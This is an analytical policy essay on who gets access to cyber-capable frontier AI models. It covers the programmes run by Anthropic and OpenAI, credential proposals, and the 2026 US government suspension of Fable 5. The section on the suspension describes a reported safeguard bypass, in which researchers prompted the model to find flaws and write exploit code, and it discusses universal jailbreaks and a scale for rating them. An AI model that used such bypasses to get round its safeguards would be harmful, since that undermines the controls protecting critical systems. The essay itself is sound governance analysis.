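Nationality is harder to judge. It is poor evidence of what a person intends, but an organisation's location matters because a government might force it to hand over its access, and because the developer may have no practical way to sue a foreign user. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five considerations that could keep an organisation out, including its legal environment, the risk that somebody would divert the capability, and the risk that somebody would compel access. Anthropic also said it would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.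 These risks are real, but an honest applicant can do little about the country she works in.

Being a paying customer is weak evidence of good intent. OpenAI tells Daybreak applicants that no contract or purchase can guarantee access, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is only for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. An agreement gives OpenAI a known customer with something to lose. But an equally careful laboratory without an agreement would be no more dangerous, so the requirement excludes some people for reasons other than risk.

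In June 2025, policy researchers proposed combining these grounds in an approach called differential access, meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers at every level of capability. Developers would promote modest capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few. They would rate each defender on maturity, meaning its ability to use the capability securely, and on criticality, meaning how much the rest of society or the security field depends on that defender.

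Organisations often rate high on one measure and low on the other. A rural hospital is critical to its patients but may have no security staff, so a developer that considers only importance would give it a tool it cannot protect, and one that considers only competence would leave it undefended. One of the proposal's remedies is to let a very small group operate the most capable system and run test attacks for everyone else, so that the hospital would get the findings without having access to the system.

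### Invited partners and open applications

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The launch partners it named for Project Glasswing were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

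In differential access terms, Anthropic selected for criticality and then checked maturity. That was a sensible rule for a developer that had no safeguards it considered good enough for a wider release, because each account protected a very large number of people and Anthropic had few accounts to watch. The rule's weakness is that an organisation has to come to the developer's attention. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which favours those with contacts and staff to lobby. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new participants in the June group, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the rule to them. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since thieves could use a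 public list to choose which accounts to steal.

OpenAI argued for a different method about a week after Glasswing began. It planned to verify thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and to automate the process over time. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An application process like this can admit competent people whom nobody at the company has heard of, and it can treat similar applicants alike if the criteria are objective.

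By the autumn OpenAI was deciding centrally who could use its strongest tools. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the "alpha testers" with full access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities in September were individuals and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies from the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. In August, OpenAI offered Daybreak Red, the higher Daybreak tier, to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November individuals could no longer apply, although OpenAI acknowledged that some might have access as an exception.

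OpenAI could fairly answer that it never promised everyone full access. The April announcement limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. On that reading, objective criteria decide who gets the moderate abilities, and OpenAI chooses who gets the dangerous ones. This position is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the April argument attractive, because defenders argue mainly about the strongest models.

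Some of OpenAI's criteria also require judgement. Besides identity, risk and intended use, OpenAI considers the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two reviewers should agree when checking the same passport, but they could easily disagree about whether a consultant in Lagos strengthens the ecosystem more than a university team in Leeds. For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check by an outside firm, Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review of "eligibility and suitability". Applicants approved for Blue are not automatically approved for Red.

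Anthropic moved the other way, from invitations towards published criteria. Its Cyber Verification Program at first offered one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced this with three tiers that also cover Mythos models. The table shows the rules as of December.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
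| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence besides identity and security controls | A description of the applicant's security work | Proof of a security programme, professional standing or recent testing work | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
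| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks each kind of organisation for different evidence. A company with its own team of testers can show a security certificate, or at least 12 months of running a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It must also confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can show an accreditation, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

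Publishing the list helps honest applicants see what they lack and prepare. It also shows impostors what to forge, so Anthropic's preference for public registries matters more than the length of the list. Getting a false entry into an accreditation body's register is much harder than writing a convincing description of a security team, which an attacker can do in an afternoon.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without fresh approval for current models, even though Anthropic chose the original members mainly for the reach of their software. New applicants go through an in-depth review that Anthropic carries out with the US government, and they must show that they have authority to attack critical systems and that Red Team Access is too narrow for their work.

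Approving a person or company doesn't settle what they will do with the model. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025 proposed vetting use cases as well as users, and Anthropic does something similar. Anthropic's approval covers security work on the organisation's own code and systems. A firm that wants to serve customers needs separate permission for each service, and it can currently apply only if its own staff run the model and customers receive finished reports or patches, not if customers could type their own prompts. An honest firm might pose little risk when it works on its own systems but considerable risk as a reseller, because it can't judge its customers' intentions any better than Anthropic can.

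### What biologists and defenders can show

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying each kind of dual-use answer to a credential. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and a classifier would assign each model answer to one. If the user lacked the credential for that category, the system might refuse and name the required credential, or in doubtful cases answer and keep a more detailed record. In the paper's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge stays open, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

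Wybitul argues that honest users lose nothing if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. This is right as long as the developer doesn't start refusing questions it used to answer for everyone. But verification gives it a reason to do so, because a refusal does less harm when the user can apply for access. Wybitul recommends restricting more questions in some fields, so that an attacker cannot assemble a forbidden answer from ordinary-looking ones. The burden on honest users may be small, since Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But those queries come disproportionately from biologists, so the average understates the burden on them.

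Credentials are less informative than they look. ORCID, one of the systems Wybitul suggests for moderate risks, gives researchers a permanent identifier that can link them to their publications, but anyone can register, so the identifier alone proves very little. A biosafety certificate shows that somebody has learned to handle dangerous organisms without causing an accident, but it is weaker evidence of whether she might cause harm on purpose. Certificates also suit people who work at a laboratory bench. A computational biologist who designs vaccines might ask about surface proteins every day but have no reason to hold a certificate, because she may never touch a virus.

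Cybersecurity defenders can often produce better evidence of good conduct, because disclosing flaws leaves a public record. A CVE credit shows that someone found a real flaw and that it reached the catalogue, often because the finder reported it. An offensive security exam such as the OSCP shows only that its holder can break into systems, a skill just as useful to a criminal. A penetration tester can also produce a client's permission for the job. The nearest equivalent for a biologist is an institution's approval of a particular experiment.

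Much of a biologist's evidence therefore depends on having an institution, while a defender can build a reputation alone. The current schemes reflect this difference. Both companies let individuals apply for some cybersecurity access, whereas OpenAI's life sciences programme assesses institutions on their governance, biosafety and security controls. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards create a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the company had set up a programme with the US government for the advanced biology abilities of Mythos 5.1 and expected to open enrolment for scientists soon. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for users approved for cybersecurity access.

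Asking more of biologists is defensible, because a mistaken approval in biology could lead to harm that a software update can't undo. It is harder to justify requiring their institution to have a contract with the developer, because a university laboratory with good biosafety controls poses the same risk whether or not it buys AI services.

### Who is left out and who gains

Anthropic gave the best estimate of how many potential users a small programme leaves out when it wrote in June that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Even if the number were only 200,000, the roughly 200 members of Glasswing would be one in a thousand of them.

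The later application schemes are open to more users, but small security firms still have difficulty getting access. A firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team tier without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and evidence of recent client work. Someone who left a large company less than a year ago to work for herself cannot meet those conditions. OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak use and directs firms with outside customers to a partner programme. A small consultancy that tests several credit unions therefore needs a separate arrangement for much the same work that a bank's internal testers can do on the bank's systems with ordinary Daybreak access.

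Location is another obstacle. Anthropic's June group covered over 15 countries, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. A defender elsewhere might still lack a recognised certificate or work under a government that Anthropic distrusts. Wybitul anticipated the certificate problem and suggested that developers work with regional authorities and review such applicants by hand until something better exists. That would help applicants who lack paperwork, but it wouldn't address the fear that a government could compel them to give it access.

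Both developers reply that people can benefit from a model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if they can receive only a patch or an alert. Anthropic was therefore working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and access for only a few selected organisations in its cybersecurity plan, and relies partly on intermediaries such as security vendors and sector bodies.

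This works well for a hospital, which wants its flaws fixed and doesn't want to query a model itself. It serves independent researchers and new security companies poorly, because their work is to investigate questions that existing products don't cover. It also gives the large vendors more power, since everyone else has to buy the results from them.

Axios wrote in June that cybersecurity companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, had Mythos Preview from April. A competitor outside Glasswing could not apply for a Mythos model with fewer cybersecurity blocks until October. Six months is a long time when models improve this quickly, and the early users could spend it learning to work with the model and building tools around it before their rivals started.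 It is unclear how much business this won them, and some of their findings also protected their rivals' customers.

Smaller organisations can get financial help, but it does not always cover the restricted models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports a far larger commitment than Anthropic's fund. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies but does not promise them model access. Anthropic also makes Claude cheaper for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, but this help covers only its public models and is separate from Glasswing, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

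A deeper objection is that private companies make these decisions and have a financial interest in them. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Axios observed that selective access lets both companies keep dangerous abilities from attackers while charging for them, at a time when both were considering going public. This doesn't show that either company has sold access to an unsafe customer. But when a developer rejects a small firm and accepts a large customer, outsiders usually can't tell whether it judged the risk correctly or favored the customer who would pay more. Published criteria help with this problem, though independent appeals would help more.

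*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes taking the decision away from developers. National AI safety institutes or a standards body would instead run a scheme that divides AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use the learning tier anonymously. The exploration tier would require registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and the frontier tier would admit only vetted organisations and purposes. Four measures would determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. A system would go into the highest tier that any measure indicates, so a developer could not get a dangerous model into the learning tier by calling it educational.

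An independent regulator would have no sales target and could apply the same rules to Anthropic and OpenAI. But the four measures classify AI systems, so someone would still have to decide which applicants get access. For the frontier tier, Toh and Jain mention legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, which are much the same criteria that the developers use now. Their frontier tier is also for organisations, so moving the decision to a regulator would not by itself help people who work alone.

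### An unaffiliated researcher applies to both

Suppose a security researcher with no employer works alone from home, looking for flaws in open-source software and earning her living from bug bounties. She has been credited with finding three CVEs. She believes she has found a serious flaw in a library that thousands of apps use to open images. She wants a model to help her confirm the flaw and then write a working exploit, because the library's maintainer doubts that anyone could use the flaw in practice.

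At Anthropic she can apply for Defense Access with a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of her work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), one applicant under the programme's earlier rules reported being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon. If Anthropic accepts her, she can use Mythos 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity blocks, and her bounty research counts as internal use. The tier covers validating a flaw but not developing exploits. The two are hard to separate, because researchers usually prove that a flaw is real by writing something that triggers it. The model might give her a file that crashes the library but refuse to help her take control of the program.

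Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. An independent researcher with three CVE credits could register a company and apply through it. A testing firm can support its application with one recent CVE credit in the firm's name, and only firms without such proof must have been registered for at least a year. She would still have to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and several other safeguards, and Anthropic warns that meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval. Some of those safeguards would reduce the risk that a thief uses her account. The rest of the change is mostly legal form, since the same person would be doing the work. Her three existing credits are the best evidence about her, but they wouldn't support the company's application because they are in her own name.

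At OpenAI she can apply for Daybreak Blue if she is at least 18. TechRepublic notes that applicants must be willing to share extended personal information, which is a real drawback in a field where many people publish under pseudonyms. Blue would reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models. It barely helped with advanced requests in OpenAI's August test of GPT-5.6 Sol, so she can't count on getting the exploit. In August she could have asked for Red, but now she would have to be one of the exceptions, and OpenAI gives no way to apply to be one.

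An automated decision may also be hard to challenge. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, an unverified post on OpenAI's community forum, a user claimed to have lost access to Blue through a fault that OpenAI had acknowledged. The user reapplied as instructed, but the system returned a result of ineligible, and support staff said they could not change it. If the account is accurate, an objective process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions made one that nobody would correct. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

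Both companies have some reason to be more careful with her than with a bank's testing team. She has no colleague who might notice a stolen laptop or strange requests late at night, and no employer who would share the blame. Neither company lets a long record of responsible disclosure make up for this at the higher tier, but a scheme in the differential access proposal of 2025 would. Developers would open dual-use abilities such as exploit generation to large numbers of independent researchers working on open-source software, and would use technical controls to manage and monitor what they did. Under this scheme she would get her exploit, but the developer would monitor her more closely than it monitors the bank.

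## When a government decides who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That month the US government barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, which led Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. The government then approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. Both interventions came within four weeks of an executive order that described the government's role as voluntary.

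### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cybersecurity abilities, not on their skill in biology.

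Under the voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. It could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model after the partners do. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for two weeks, everyone else would wait about six weeks.

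The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This limits only what the order itself creates, and another clause preserves any power that an agency already has by law. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, and used it ten days later.

Some free-market analysts cautiously welcomed the order. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction. But he warned that without clear criteria for covered models and trusted partners, an administration could use the process against companies it was in conflict with. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, preferred the order to the "current informal approach".

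### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended all access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

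The department acted under export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers that night and left its older models running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

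### Why a nationality rule can close a model to everyone

A nationality rule bases access only on citizenship, not on the risk a user poses. Under the June directive, a security analyst at a British hospital lost her access, while an American fraudster could in principle have kept his. The rule also didn't match the government's worry that somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Such a trick works equally well for users of any nationality, and a foreign intelligence service could steal an American's account to use it.

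There is a reasonable case for applying the rule to users who are abroad. The most capable attackers often work for foreign states. The June order told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that threat means little to somebody in another country. This argument doesn't explain blocking a foreign engineer who lives in California, because the police can arrest her as easily as they can her American colleagues.

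Sorting users by nationality is also difficult. An online service may know little more about a customer than an email address and a payment card. An IP address suggests where a device is but doesn't show its owner's citizenship. An American driving licence helps establish identity, but it doesn't prove citizenship because states also issue licences to foreign residents. A passport would establish nationality, but only for people who have one and are willing to upload it. Anthropic, which described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, had no time to build such a check before it had to comply.

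Business customers make the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction could extend to requests that arrive through other companies' software and automated agents. It could also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets controlled technology without anything leaving the country. Suppose a bank in Chicago sends Anthropic requests from 3,000 employees through one account. Anthropic can tell that the requests come from the bank, but not which employee sent each one. The bank would have to identify which employees are foreign nationals and block their requests to the model, along with requests from any software working for them. Its personnel office may have a record of employees' nationalities, but its coding tools probably aren't set up to check it.

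A risk-based scheme can tolerate some mistaken admissions, because classifiers and monitoring still apply to whoever gets in. Under a ban on all foreign nationals, each mistake is a breach. If 50 million foreigners tried to log in and a very good check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, there would be 50,000 breaches. Anthropic could be sure of having none that night only by switching the model off.

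### How the models came back

Two weeks later the government chose a simpler approach, a list of approved organisations. On 26 June it told Anthropic that Mythos 5 could return to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. The list covered over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

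The less restricted model, Mythos 5, therefore came back first, while the public still had no access to the guarded one, Fable 5. That order makes sense if the worry is about safeguards, because the government doubted the classifiers that Fable 5 depends on, and Mythos 5 depends mainly on having trustworthy users.

On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reported that OpenAI had limited the release at the administration's request and had not named the customers. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", but it also had its own reasons for a gradual release. It said that Sol did not cross its risk threshold, presumably meaning the Critical grade,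 since it rated the model High. But it conceded that combining Sol with other tools might create risks it had not foreseen. GPT-5.6 became publicly available on 9 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, so the approved customers had access 13 days before the public.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. In a letter quoted by 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also publicly promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, technical staff to help with testing, and computing capacity for government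 research.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users worldwide, whatever their nationality. The only technical change was a new classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers too. Access to Mythos 5 took longer to restore. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

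### The dispute over the evidence

The administration said it acted on national security grounds, because hostile actors might "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards). This fear had some basis. Fable had the same abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the alarm on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a similar point from Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote that if you describe your product as a munition, "eventually a government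 takes you at your word".

Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. This was much less than a universal jailbreak. Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and cheap.

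Anthropic had a stake in that result, so outside opinion matters. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, some of them Chinese, already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic also reported that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

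On the public evidence, the critics were right about the Amazon report. Cutting off Fable 5 did not take the demonstrated ability away from anyone, because an attacker could get it from a dozen other places. The government may have had evidence it did not share, but its letter contained no specifics, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

A better argument for the directive is that officials could not tell within a few hours whether a small bypass would lead to a large one, so they stopped access while they checked. That would justify a short pause, but not a rule based on nationality or leaving GPT-5.5 unrestricted when it could do the same thing.

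Some observers suspected a different motive, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The administration also restricted OpenAI's model, which counts somewhat against the lawfare explanation. Still, only Anthropic got a compulsory order, and Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

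Neither company argued that the government should stay out. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily others can find them.

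The Amazon technique shows why such a scale is useful and where people would disagree about it. As Anthropic describes it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. That is easy to do and to discover, so it might score high on the last two measures, but it would score close to zero for added ability. Anthropic would presumably say that the low score should decide the matter. It would be right in this case, but a company shouldn't set the weights for judging its own product.

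Objections in Congress were more about the lack of legal rules than the lack of evidence. In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach". *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they asked what standards made a model a national security risk, which agencies decided, what legal authority supported the export orders, and what recourse companies had. They also asked how officials would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who posed no real risk.

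The senators warned that customers would move to Chinese models if Washington could shut off American ones without notice. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thought that price and the freedom to download and adapt Chinese models mattered more, but he agreed that the unpredictability made things worse.

### The trusted partner list

Citing two anonymous sources, CNBC reported in mid-July that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews.com republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). According to Quartz (2026), one of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for, would act as a central body with authority over partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier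 AI* went further and stated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists now needed explicit government approval.

A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That may be accurate as a description of the law, but a company deciding whether to refuse a request in July would have remembered what happened to Anthropic in June. It is hard to turn down a request from an agency that has just shown it can close a product in one evening.

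Officials finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, and on 4 August the White House went through it with invited companies at a closed meeting but did not publish the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the contents, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. A covered model is a closed one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but the framework does not clearly define either term. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which the government could hardly restrict to approved partners once anyone had downloaded them.

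None of this shows who qualifies as a trusted partner. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The available clues to the criteria are indirect:

- The June order says partners should "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.
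- The organisations that got Mythos 5 back in June were American, and they operated or defended critical infrastructure.
- In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for safety, until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying a Politico report, quotes a senior official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model".

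The administration seems to have selected for criticality, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, favouring American organisations whose failure would hurt many people. It is unclear how far it checked their maturity. A milder preference for Americans also remained after the June directive. Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations, although the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

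In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its policy on Britain, according to the Reuters story *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. An allied government's testing agency had apparently lost its early access and regained it within weeks, and had to follow both changes in the newspapers.

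Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, criticizing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to increase oversight, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models with the government's approval.

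The administration's reply was mostly about speed. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that he wanted to protect essential systems with the best technology as quickly as possible and avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that could slow innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. Informal arrangements can move faster than a statute, but a company that doesn't know the rules can't move fast because it has to wait to be told what it may do.

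The framework was still confidential that month. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or even say whether one had taken place. On 3 December officials met OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set dates for work on external auditors, board committees and controls on how models behave. The announcement contained nothing about how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

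### What an accountable process would need

Publishing the criteria would be the easiest improvement. The government has a fair reason to keep its benchmark questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to underperform on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the conditions for becoming a partner. It isn't dangerous for a water company to know that it must serve a certain number of people, use hardware security keys and name a responsible employee. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official gave a much weaker reason for the secrecy, saying that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

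Criteria should also cover whether to restrict a model at all. The June episode suggests that officials should have to compare the ability they fear with what people can already get elsewhere. If they had run the Amazon prompts through GPT-5.5 before writing to Anthropic, they would have learned that the directive could not keep the ability from anyone.

The government should also give its reasons in writing. Anthropic had to guess which report lay behind the directive, and guessing makes a security flaw harder to fix. Some evidence will be classified, but officials can show it to company staff with security clearance, and can usually describe the problem without revealing how they found it. Organisations refused a place on a partner list should get reasons too. A hospital that learns its account security was too weak can improve it and apply again.

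An appeal would let someone outside the deciding agency check those reasons. The June order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so any company that sued, including a rejected partner, would need another legal basis. In an emergency, the government could still act first, provided that an independent panel with technical experts reviewed the case within days. Users need to be able to appeal as well as developers. Anthropic had direct access to the Commerce Secretary and got its model back in under three weeks, but a small security firm left off the list has no such contacts.

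Finally, each restriction should expire unless the agency renews it on fresh evidence. On the day of CNBC's report in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which The Next Web said had matched or exceeded Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark doesn't establish equal skill at hacking, but a release like this should prompt officials to review their restrictions. A 30-day limit would have forced a review of the Anthropic directive by 12 July. The order of 2 June limits the government's own examination of a model to 30 days, but it doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model to themselves.

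## Verifying applicants and securing their accounts

Whether a developer or a government sets the criteria for access, someone has to check that each applicant meets them and then make sure, for as long as access lasts, that only the approved person uses the account. OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses, and legal attestations (formal declarations that bind the applicant).

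### From application to activation

At Anthropic, only an owner or administrator can apply for an organisation, and approval covers only the account they apply from. If the organisation uses Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic also has the applicant run a command to show that they administer the cloud account. These steps establish who controls an account, but not whether it belongs to the organisation named on it, since anybody can open an account and call it St Mary's Hospital. An email address at the hospital's domain is better evidence, but someone who has taken over a nurse's mailbox would have one too.

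According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need an original, physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, scans, employee badges or driving licences stored on a phone. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, runs the check. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* explains that the selfie is used to match the face to the document and to detect "liveness", meaning that a living person and not a photograph is in front of the camera.

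Passing an identity check shows that someone who resembles the photo on a genuine-looking document sat in front of a camera that day. It doesn't show who will use the account afterwards, and a criminal might pay a stranger to take the check. It also doesn't reveal intent, so someone with a clean record who is planning a first crime passes as easily as anyone else.

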